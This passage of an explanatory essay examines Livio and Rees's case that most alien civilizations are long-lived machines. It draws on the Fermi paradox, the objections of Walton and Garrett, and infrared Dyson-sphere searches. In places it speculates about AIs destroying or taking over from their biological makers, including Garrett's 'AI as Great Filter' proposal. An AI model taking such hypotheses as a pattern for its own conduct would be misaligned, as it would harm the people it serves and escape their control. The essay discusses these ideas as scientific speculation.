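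Livio offered the ozone model only to show that a link could exist, and he pointed out that if the link is very loose, Carter's argument applies again. In *Cosmology and life* (2003), he called the argument "quite powerful and not easily refutable" and his own answer a toy model. In *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018), he wrote that he would not claim to have completely refuted the argument, and that even a complete refutation would not mean that other civilizations exist.

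There is also some reason to doubt the mechanism. In 2017 Livio and Silk wrote that oxygen became an important part of the air entirely because of living things, and that it built up slowly because rocks absorbed it first. If the rocks controlled the rate, the star's ultraviolet light matters much less. Livio and Silk also reported an estimate that Earth's biosphere has only about another billion years left. If the available time ends then, rather than when the Sun dies, humans arrived after roughly four fifths of it had passed, which makes the coincidence Carter noticed even closer.

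Other objections don't depend on ozone. The 2018 review describes one by P. A. Wilson, who pointed out that Carter had left out the possibility that evolution might typically take somewhat less time than a star lasts. Wilson also noted that a single planet is very little evidence about what is typical. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, doubted that fixed timescales exist, because much besides the star affects whether a planet stays habitable. Together these objections make Carter's conclusion far from certain, but they aren't evidence that alien civilizations exist. Rees and Livio simply suppose that they do, and in Nautilus they allow that intelligence may be like a lottery win that has happened only once.

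In the 1999 paper, Livio also roughly estimated the head start. He reasoned that carbon-based life should begin around the time when stars were producing the most carbon, and a computer simulation put this when the universe was about 5.6 billion years old. Allowing time for evolution, he estimated that civilizations would most likely emerge once the universe was older than about 10 billion years. He took its present age to be 13 billion years, so a typical civilization would be at most about 3 billion years ahead of us, and many would have a much smaller lead. The argument he made with Rees still holds, because it requires only enough time for machines to replace their makers.

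### Who argued it first?

The idea long predates Livio's interest in it. In 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway warned that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must accept that the automata will dominate it. That year the astronomers Iosif Shklovsky and Carl Sagan wrote that humans would very likely create artificial beings more advanced and longer-lived than themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec called Earth's future "postbiological" in 1988, and Davies and the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak raised the possibility of machine aliens in the 1990s.

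Dick turned these suggestions into a full argument in 2003. He defined a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood, and he based his argument for it on the age of civilizations, their lifetimes and the speed of cultural evolution. He cited several astronomers, including Livio, on the age. Dick thus used the 1999 paper, which Livio had expressly limited to carbon-based civilizations, to support the case for machine aliens 14 years before Livio and Silk put forward the idea.

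Shostak (2009), in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, focused on how soon AI follows radio. On Earth, as he later told Live Science, people invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945. He concluded that astronomers who search only habitable planets may be chasing "a very short-lived prey". In 2016, Schneider listed Davies, Dick, Rees and Shostak as people who shared her view. Livio and Silk's closing note appeared three months later.

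The historian Rebecca Charbonneau is skeptical of the whole tradition. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024), she argues that SETI scientists project their worries about their own civilization onto aliens. During the Cold War they imagined civilizations that destroyed themselves, and now that people worry about AI, they expect to find AI. The origin of an idea doesn't make it false, but her criticism shows how little evidence there is for the forecast, which generalizes from one planet where the transition hasn't happened yet.

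Much of the argument in Livio's later articles with Rees was already in Rees's 2015 answer to an Edge question that Livio also answered. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees wrote about the "chemical and metabolic limits" of brains, the computers that escape those limits and the "cerebrations of AI", in sentences that reappear almost unchanged in both joint articles. He also argued that planets around older stars had a head start and concluded that aliens had probably left the organic stage long ago, a conclusion Livio did not draw that year. Rees repeated the points about unsynchronized planets, the "brief sliver of time" and unknowable motives in an article for The Conversation, adapted partly from a talk he gave in 2018.

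Livio's own contribution is easier to see in the astronomy. The Nautilus passage on how an advanced civilization would get energy from starlight or fusion, and be detectable by its waste heat, follows his 2017 article with Silk almost word for word. So does the comparison of the Solar System's age with the galaxy's. Livio didn't originate the reasoning about brains and computers, which first appeared under Rees's name, but he endorsed it by signing the joint articles.

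## If machine civilizations exist, why do we see none, and what should we look for?

Rees and Livio's case for machine aliens seems to make the Fermi paradox harder to resolve. If civilizations last only a few thousand years, it isn't surprising that we see none, because most would have ended long before anyone on Earth built a radio telescope. But machines that last for billions of years would still be there, and they would have had ample time to cross the galaxy without needing air, food or habitable planets on the way.

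### Quiet machines

In Scientific American, Rees and Livio ask whether long-lived electronic civilizations seriously worsen the Fermi paradox, and answer "not really". They write that most people who puzzle over the paradox imagine aliens as aggressive and expansionist. Natural selection put at least some premium on the survival of the fittest, but Rees and Livio expect it to play no part in the evolution of machines, which therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". The machines might last a billion years and lead quiet, contemplative lives.

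This shows only that machines could be quiet, because natural selection is not the only possible cause of expansion. Bostrom has argued that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine a reason to gather resources, because energy and matter are useful for most purposes. A machine whose only goal was to think, for example, could think more with the resources of a second star.

Two years earlier, in Nautilus, Rees and Livio were more even-handed. They imagined contemplative machines, but also expansionist ones that would spread through the galaxy by reproducing themselves and become too conspicuous for other civilizations to miss. They concluded that we can't tell whether the Fermi paradox reflects the machines' "absence or simply their preference".

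They also suggested that machines might hibernate for billions of years, until the radiation that fills space is much colder than it is now. Erasing a bit can give off less heat at lower temperatures, so a civilization that waited might do more computing with the same energy. The wait would be very long, because the universe will take about 11 billion years to double in size, and that will only halve the radiation's temperature.

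Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković worked out a similar idea in 2017 and estimated that waiting long enough for the background radiation to cool could multiply the amount of computing by about 10³⁰. Two years later Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that a computer could instead discharge its unwanted bits into the vast amounts of matter that are still far from equilibrium, and could do so just as efficiently today. If they are right, machines gain nothing by waiting.

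Livio has given other explanations for the silence. In 2017 he and Silk suggested that we might fail to recognize or decode a machine's signals. In a 2024 Science Friday interview, *How The Origin Of Life On Earth Can Help Find Life*, he said that civilizations a billion years ahead of us have probably found us already and aren't interested, much as we don't try to communicate with worms. He didn't mention machines in that interview. Either explanation would account for the lack of messages, but not for the lack of visible engineering, since a civilization with no interest in us could still build things we would see.

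### Copying errors and the single exception

The earth scientist Craig Walton, who studies the origin of life, argues in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that natural selection would probably return among machines able to reproduce. Darwinian evolution needs variation, a way for copies to inherit the differences, and a non-random process that favors some variants over others, but it doesn't need living cells. AI consists of code, developers already choose between versions of it, and copying introduces errors.

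He thinks even perfect copying would not prevent this across a galaxy. Signals take so long to cross a galaxy that the parts of a galaxy-wide AI couldn't keep their information identical. Each part would also have to adapt to local energy and materials to reproduce. The copies would diverge, and those that spread best would become the most common.

The argument is convincing for machines that spread, but Rees and Livio are describing machines that don't. Walton accepts that an AI determined to escape evolution could not expand at all. Selection cannot act on a single machine that repairs itself and never reproduces, because there is no population. Engineers can also make copying errors extremely rare by comparing several copies and correcting the differences. Walton gives good reasons to think that machines would keep expanding once they started, but his reasons for thinking they must start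 are much weaker.

He also objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would be unlikely to lose all interest in expanding. That would be odd, but Rees and Livio don't say that machines kill their makers. They write that inorganic intelligence may overtake or transcend humans, and in Nautilus they describe human settlers gradually turning themselves into machines.

Walton comes closer to the main difficulty when he tells a reader that alien AIs would have to choose not to expand "every single time". A single exception would break the silence. Suppose again that one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every 10 million years and that half of them become machines. That gives 250 machine civilizations over five billion years. If each has a 99 percent chance of staying quiet for good, the chance that all 250 do so is about 8 percent. If there have been only five machine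 civilizations, the chance is 95 percent, but then the silence is mainly due to the rarity of civilizations and has very little to do with the machines' peaceful habits.

The 8 percent figure depends on the civilizations deciding independently, but every sufficiently advanced mind might discover the same good reason to stay at home. Rees and Livio can't easily argue this, because they hold that we can't fathom the machines' motives. One of Walton's readers suggested instead that travel between stars is too hard even for machines. Walton answered that human probes are already leaving the solar system. That is true but does little to answer the objection, because Voyager 1 would need more than 70,000 years at its present speed to cover the distance to the nearest star, and it can't build a copy of itself.

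### Michael Garrett's early end

The astronomer Michael Garrett, of the University of Manchester, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same silence. In a 2024 paper, which Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) quotes at length, he proposes that AI itself is the Great Filter. Technology for living on other planets develops much more slowly than AI, so a species faces the dangers of AI while it still lives on only one planet. Garrett estimates that if AI causes disasters before the species can settle elsewhere, a civilization able to communicate lasts only 100 to 200 years.

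Garrett agrees with Rees and Livio that machines would be well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. But he takes the absence of visible signs as evidence that machine civilizations are extremely rare or don't exist, whereas Rees and Livio think they may be quiet.

Walton's point about killer machines is a better objection to Garrett. An AI that destroyed its makers and survived could settle the galaxy itself, so his explanation works only if the disaster destroys the machines too. A nuclear war started with AI-controlled weapons might do that, but a takeover by a superintelligent AI would not. Garrett's explanation also requires nearly every civilization to fail. He thinks all of them will probably misjudge the effects of AI badly. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, finds this claim too pessimistic and too dependent on our own outlook. Garrett recommends that astronomers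 survey the whole sky, because if civilizations are so brief that only a handful exist at any moment, the few stars chosen for a closer look will almost certainly be the wrong ones.

### Would we find the machines first?

If Rees and Livio are right about why we see no machine civilizations, they have less reason to expect that the first aliens we detect will be machines. They expect this because machines should greatly outnumber biological civilizations, but a detection also depends on how easy each kind is to notice. If there are 50,000 machine civilizations for every biological one, but each is 50,000 times less likely to be noticed than a species that uses radio, the first detection is as likely to be of living beings as of machines. If the machines are hibernating, we are more likely to detect living beings first.

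Rees and Livio partly avoid this problem because they think a signal we detect is more likely to be a by-product or malfunction of some enormously complex machine than a deliberate message. We might not recognize a message anyway, because efficient compression removes predictable patterns and makes it look almost like noise. In Nautilus, they also recommend looking for artifacts in the solar system, where a swarm of microscopic probes could have gone unnoticed.

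A machine civilization could also stay at home and send no messages while using an enormous amount of energy. We would then have no visits or signals from it to resolve the Fermi paradox, but it would be visible to an infrared telescope.

### Waste heat

Livio and Silk argued in 2017 that waste heat is a better sign of advanced technology than radio. An advanced species may regard radio as archaic and abandon it soon after inventing it, so few civilizations would be using it at any one time. They also cite an estimate that our own signals have reached about 1 percent of the galaxy and that a reply becomes likely in about 1,500 years, once about half of the suitable planets have received them.

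That estimate is far too optimistic. In a century, radio waves cover a circle with a radius of 100 light-years, which is a few millionths of the area of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. After another 1,500 years, they will have covered about 0.1 percent. The correction greatly strengthens Livio and Silk's case against waiting for a reply, although aliens could have started transmitting long before they heard from us.

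Heat is harder to avoid. Whatever a civilization does with the energy it collects, some of it ends up as heat, and its equipment would grow hotter and hotter unless that heat escaped. Suppose that a black shell surrounds the Sun at Earth's distance, absorbs all the sunlight and radiates only from its outer surface. Each square meter receives 1,361 watts and, once the temperature is steady, must give off the same amount. A black surface radiates 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter multiplied by the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, so

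temperature = (1,361 ÷ (5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^(1/4) ≈ 394 K, or about 121°C

Earth is much cooler at the same distance because it absorbs sunlight on one side but radiates from its whole surface. An object at 394 K glows brightest at a wavelength of about 7.4 micrometers, in the mid-infrared, whereas the Sun peaks near 0.5 micrometers. A distant astronomer would see an infrared source as powerful as the Sun, but no visible star.

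Machines that prefer to think in the cold would need a larger shell. A shell at 30 K would have to be about 170 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and it would glow brightest near 100 micrometers. NASA's WISE satellite, which supplied the data for most large searches, observed wavelengths only up to about 22 micrometers. The machines that Rees and Livio imagine could therefore be among the hardest to find. Livio and Silk welcomed a proposed Japanese space telescope for longer infrared wavelengths, but the Japanese and European space agencies dropped it in 2020.

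Dust is the main source of false alarms, because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. Livio and Silk discuss a WISE survey of about 100,000 galaxies, published in 2015. Roger Griffith and colleagues found five red spiral galaxies in it that were unusually bright in the mid-infrared but faint in the near-ultraviolet. A galaxy that is bright in the mid-infrared is usually forming many stars, and the young ones should make it bright in the ultraviolet as well. Livio and Silk note that large amounts of dust in these galaxies could explain the mismatch. Griffith's team found no galaxy in which a civilization could be converting more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat.

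Boyajian's star sometimes dims by as much as 21 percent for a few days, and some people wondered whether aliens were building a Dyson sphere around it. Livio and Silk thought it considerably more likely that the star had swallowed a planet and was fading back to normal. Later observations showed that the dips are deeper in blue light than in red, which fits fine dust but not a solid structure.

In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues compared the visible and infrared light of about five million stars in a search called Project Hephaistos. After removing those with an obvious natural explanation, they had seven candidates for partial Dyson spheres, all red dwarfs. Warm dust rarely surrounds such stars, which made the seven interesting. But Garrett and two colleagues soon found radio sources close to three of them in the sky, and argued that the sources were distant, dusty galaxies whose infrared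 light had blended with that of the stars in the blurry WISE images. They calculated that such chance alignments could probably account for all seven. In 2025, sharper radio images of one source revealed the active black hole of a background galaxy.

In 2024, Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg published a separate search of nearly five million stars more like the Sun. They found 53 with unexplained extra infrared light, which may come from the dust of colliding planets or asteroids.

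We can learn more from these results about expansionist machines than about quiet ones. An expansionist civilization that harvested most of its galaxy's light should have stood out in the survey of 100,000 galaxies. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If 50 stay-at-home machine civilizations had each built a Dyson sphere around one of them, a random sample of five million stars would contain, on average, at most 0.0025 Dyson spheres. Astronomers could repeat the search hundreds of times with different stars and still find nothing.

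### *Is Earth Exceptional?*

All these explanations leave open how often life begins, which is the subject of Livio and Szostak's *Is Earth Exceptional?* (2024). The reader's review *Yet another take on the origin of life, here and afar* (2025) says the book has six chapters on the origin of life on Earth, six on the search for it elsewhere, and a summary. In *A Nobel laureate on the possibility of life on other planets*, Szostak told Barss (2025) that he had dealt mainly with the laboratory work and Livio with the astronomy.

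Most reviewers liked *Is Earth Exceptional?* but found the chemistry hard going. Publishers Weekly called it "probing if dense", and Kirkus Reviews suspected that some readers would be relieved to reach the astronomy in chapter 7. Steve Donoghue was much harsher in Open Letters Review, where he called the book condescending. One of his examples is a passage explaining that the planets of the solar system are easier to study than those of other stars because they are closer.

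The chemistry of life's origin affects the odds that life exists elsewhere. In modern cells, DNA and RNA carry the instructions for making proteins, but cells need proteins to make DNA and RNA. If all three had to appear at once, life would be a freak accident. In *The Chicken-And-Egg Problem Of The Origin Of Life*, an excerpt from their book, Livio and Szostak write that because of this view, very few astronomers in the 1950s were willing to say they believed in extraterrestrial life. Biochemists later discovered that RNA can speed up chemical reactions as well as carry information, so the first cells may have relied on RNA alone. Livio told Science Friday that chemists have found plausible ways for two of RNA's four bases to form on the early Earth, and that the same chemistry yields 12 of the 20 amino acids in proteins.

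Despite this progress, Livio and Szostak are not confident that life is common. The Milky Way may have as many as a billion Earth-size planets in habitable zones, but *A Nobel-Prize Winner and Astrophysicist on the Origins of Life* calls it "at best premature" to conclude that some must have life. The necessary reactions must happen in the right order and in the same place, and nobody can calculate how likely that is. If the chance is less than one in a billion per planet, we should expect less than one other living world in the galaxy. Livio said in the interview that learning about the chemistry had made him less surprised that we have found nothing.

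He still expects a discovery within one or two decades, and said he would be amazed if Mars showed no sign of past life. It is hard to see how he can be so confident about Mars when he has "no idea" how probable life is. Big Think's review of the book explains the authors' Zero-One-Infinity principle, under which a single independent example of life beyond Earth would be enough to assume that there are many more. Our own existence can't serve as such evidence, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had begun. Life on Mars might not count either, because meteorites travel between the two planets and might have carried microbes, so scientists would first have to show that it had a separate origin.

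Failing to find life would also be informative. In 2017 Livio and Silk reported that astronomers would have to examine at least three dozen Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars, and find no life on any of them, before they could say that fewer than about 10 percent have detectable life. If 10 percent did have it, the chance of finding none in 36 would be about 2 percent. Even then, the galaxy could still have tens of millions of planets with life.

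Intelligent life might be rare even if bacteria are everywhere. According to Barss, Livio and Szostak suggest that the step from simple to complex organisms may be less likely than the origin of life, and complex life need not become intelligent. Fewer intelligent species would mean fewer species to build machines.

Livio and Szostak's public statements and the reviews don't make clear whether their book draws any conclusion about machine aliens. Universe Today's *Book Review* mentions SETI among the searches that could succeed this century, but gives no details of what the book says about technosignatures. The publisher's description includes the phrase "life as we know it and life as we don't", which could refer to unfamiliar chemistry as easily as to machines. Livio and Szostak discuss neither technosignatures nor machine intelligence in their summary of the book, and neither subject comes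 up in Livio's interview with Science Friday or Szostak's with Barss. These sources give no basis for attributing to Szostak the views that Livio published with Rees.
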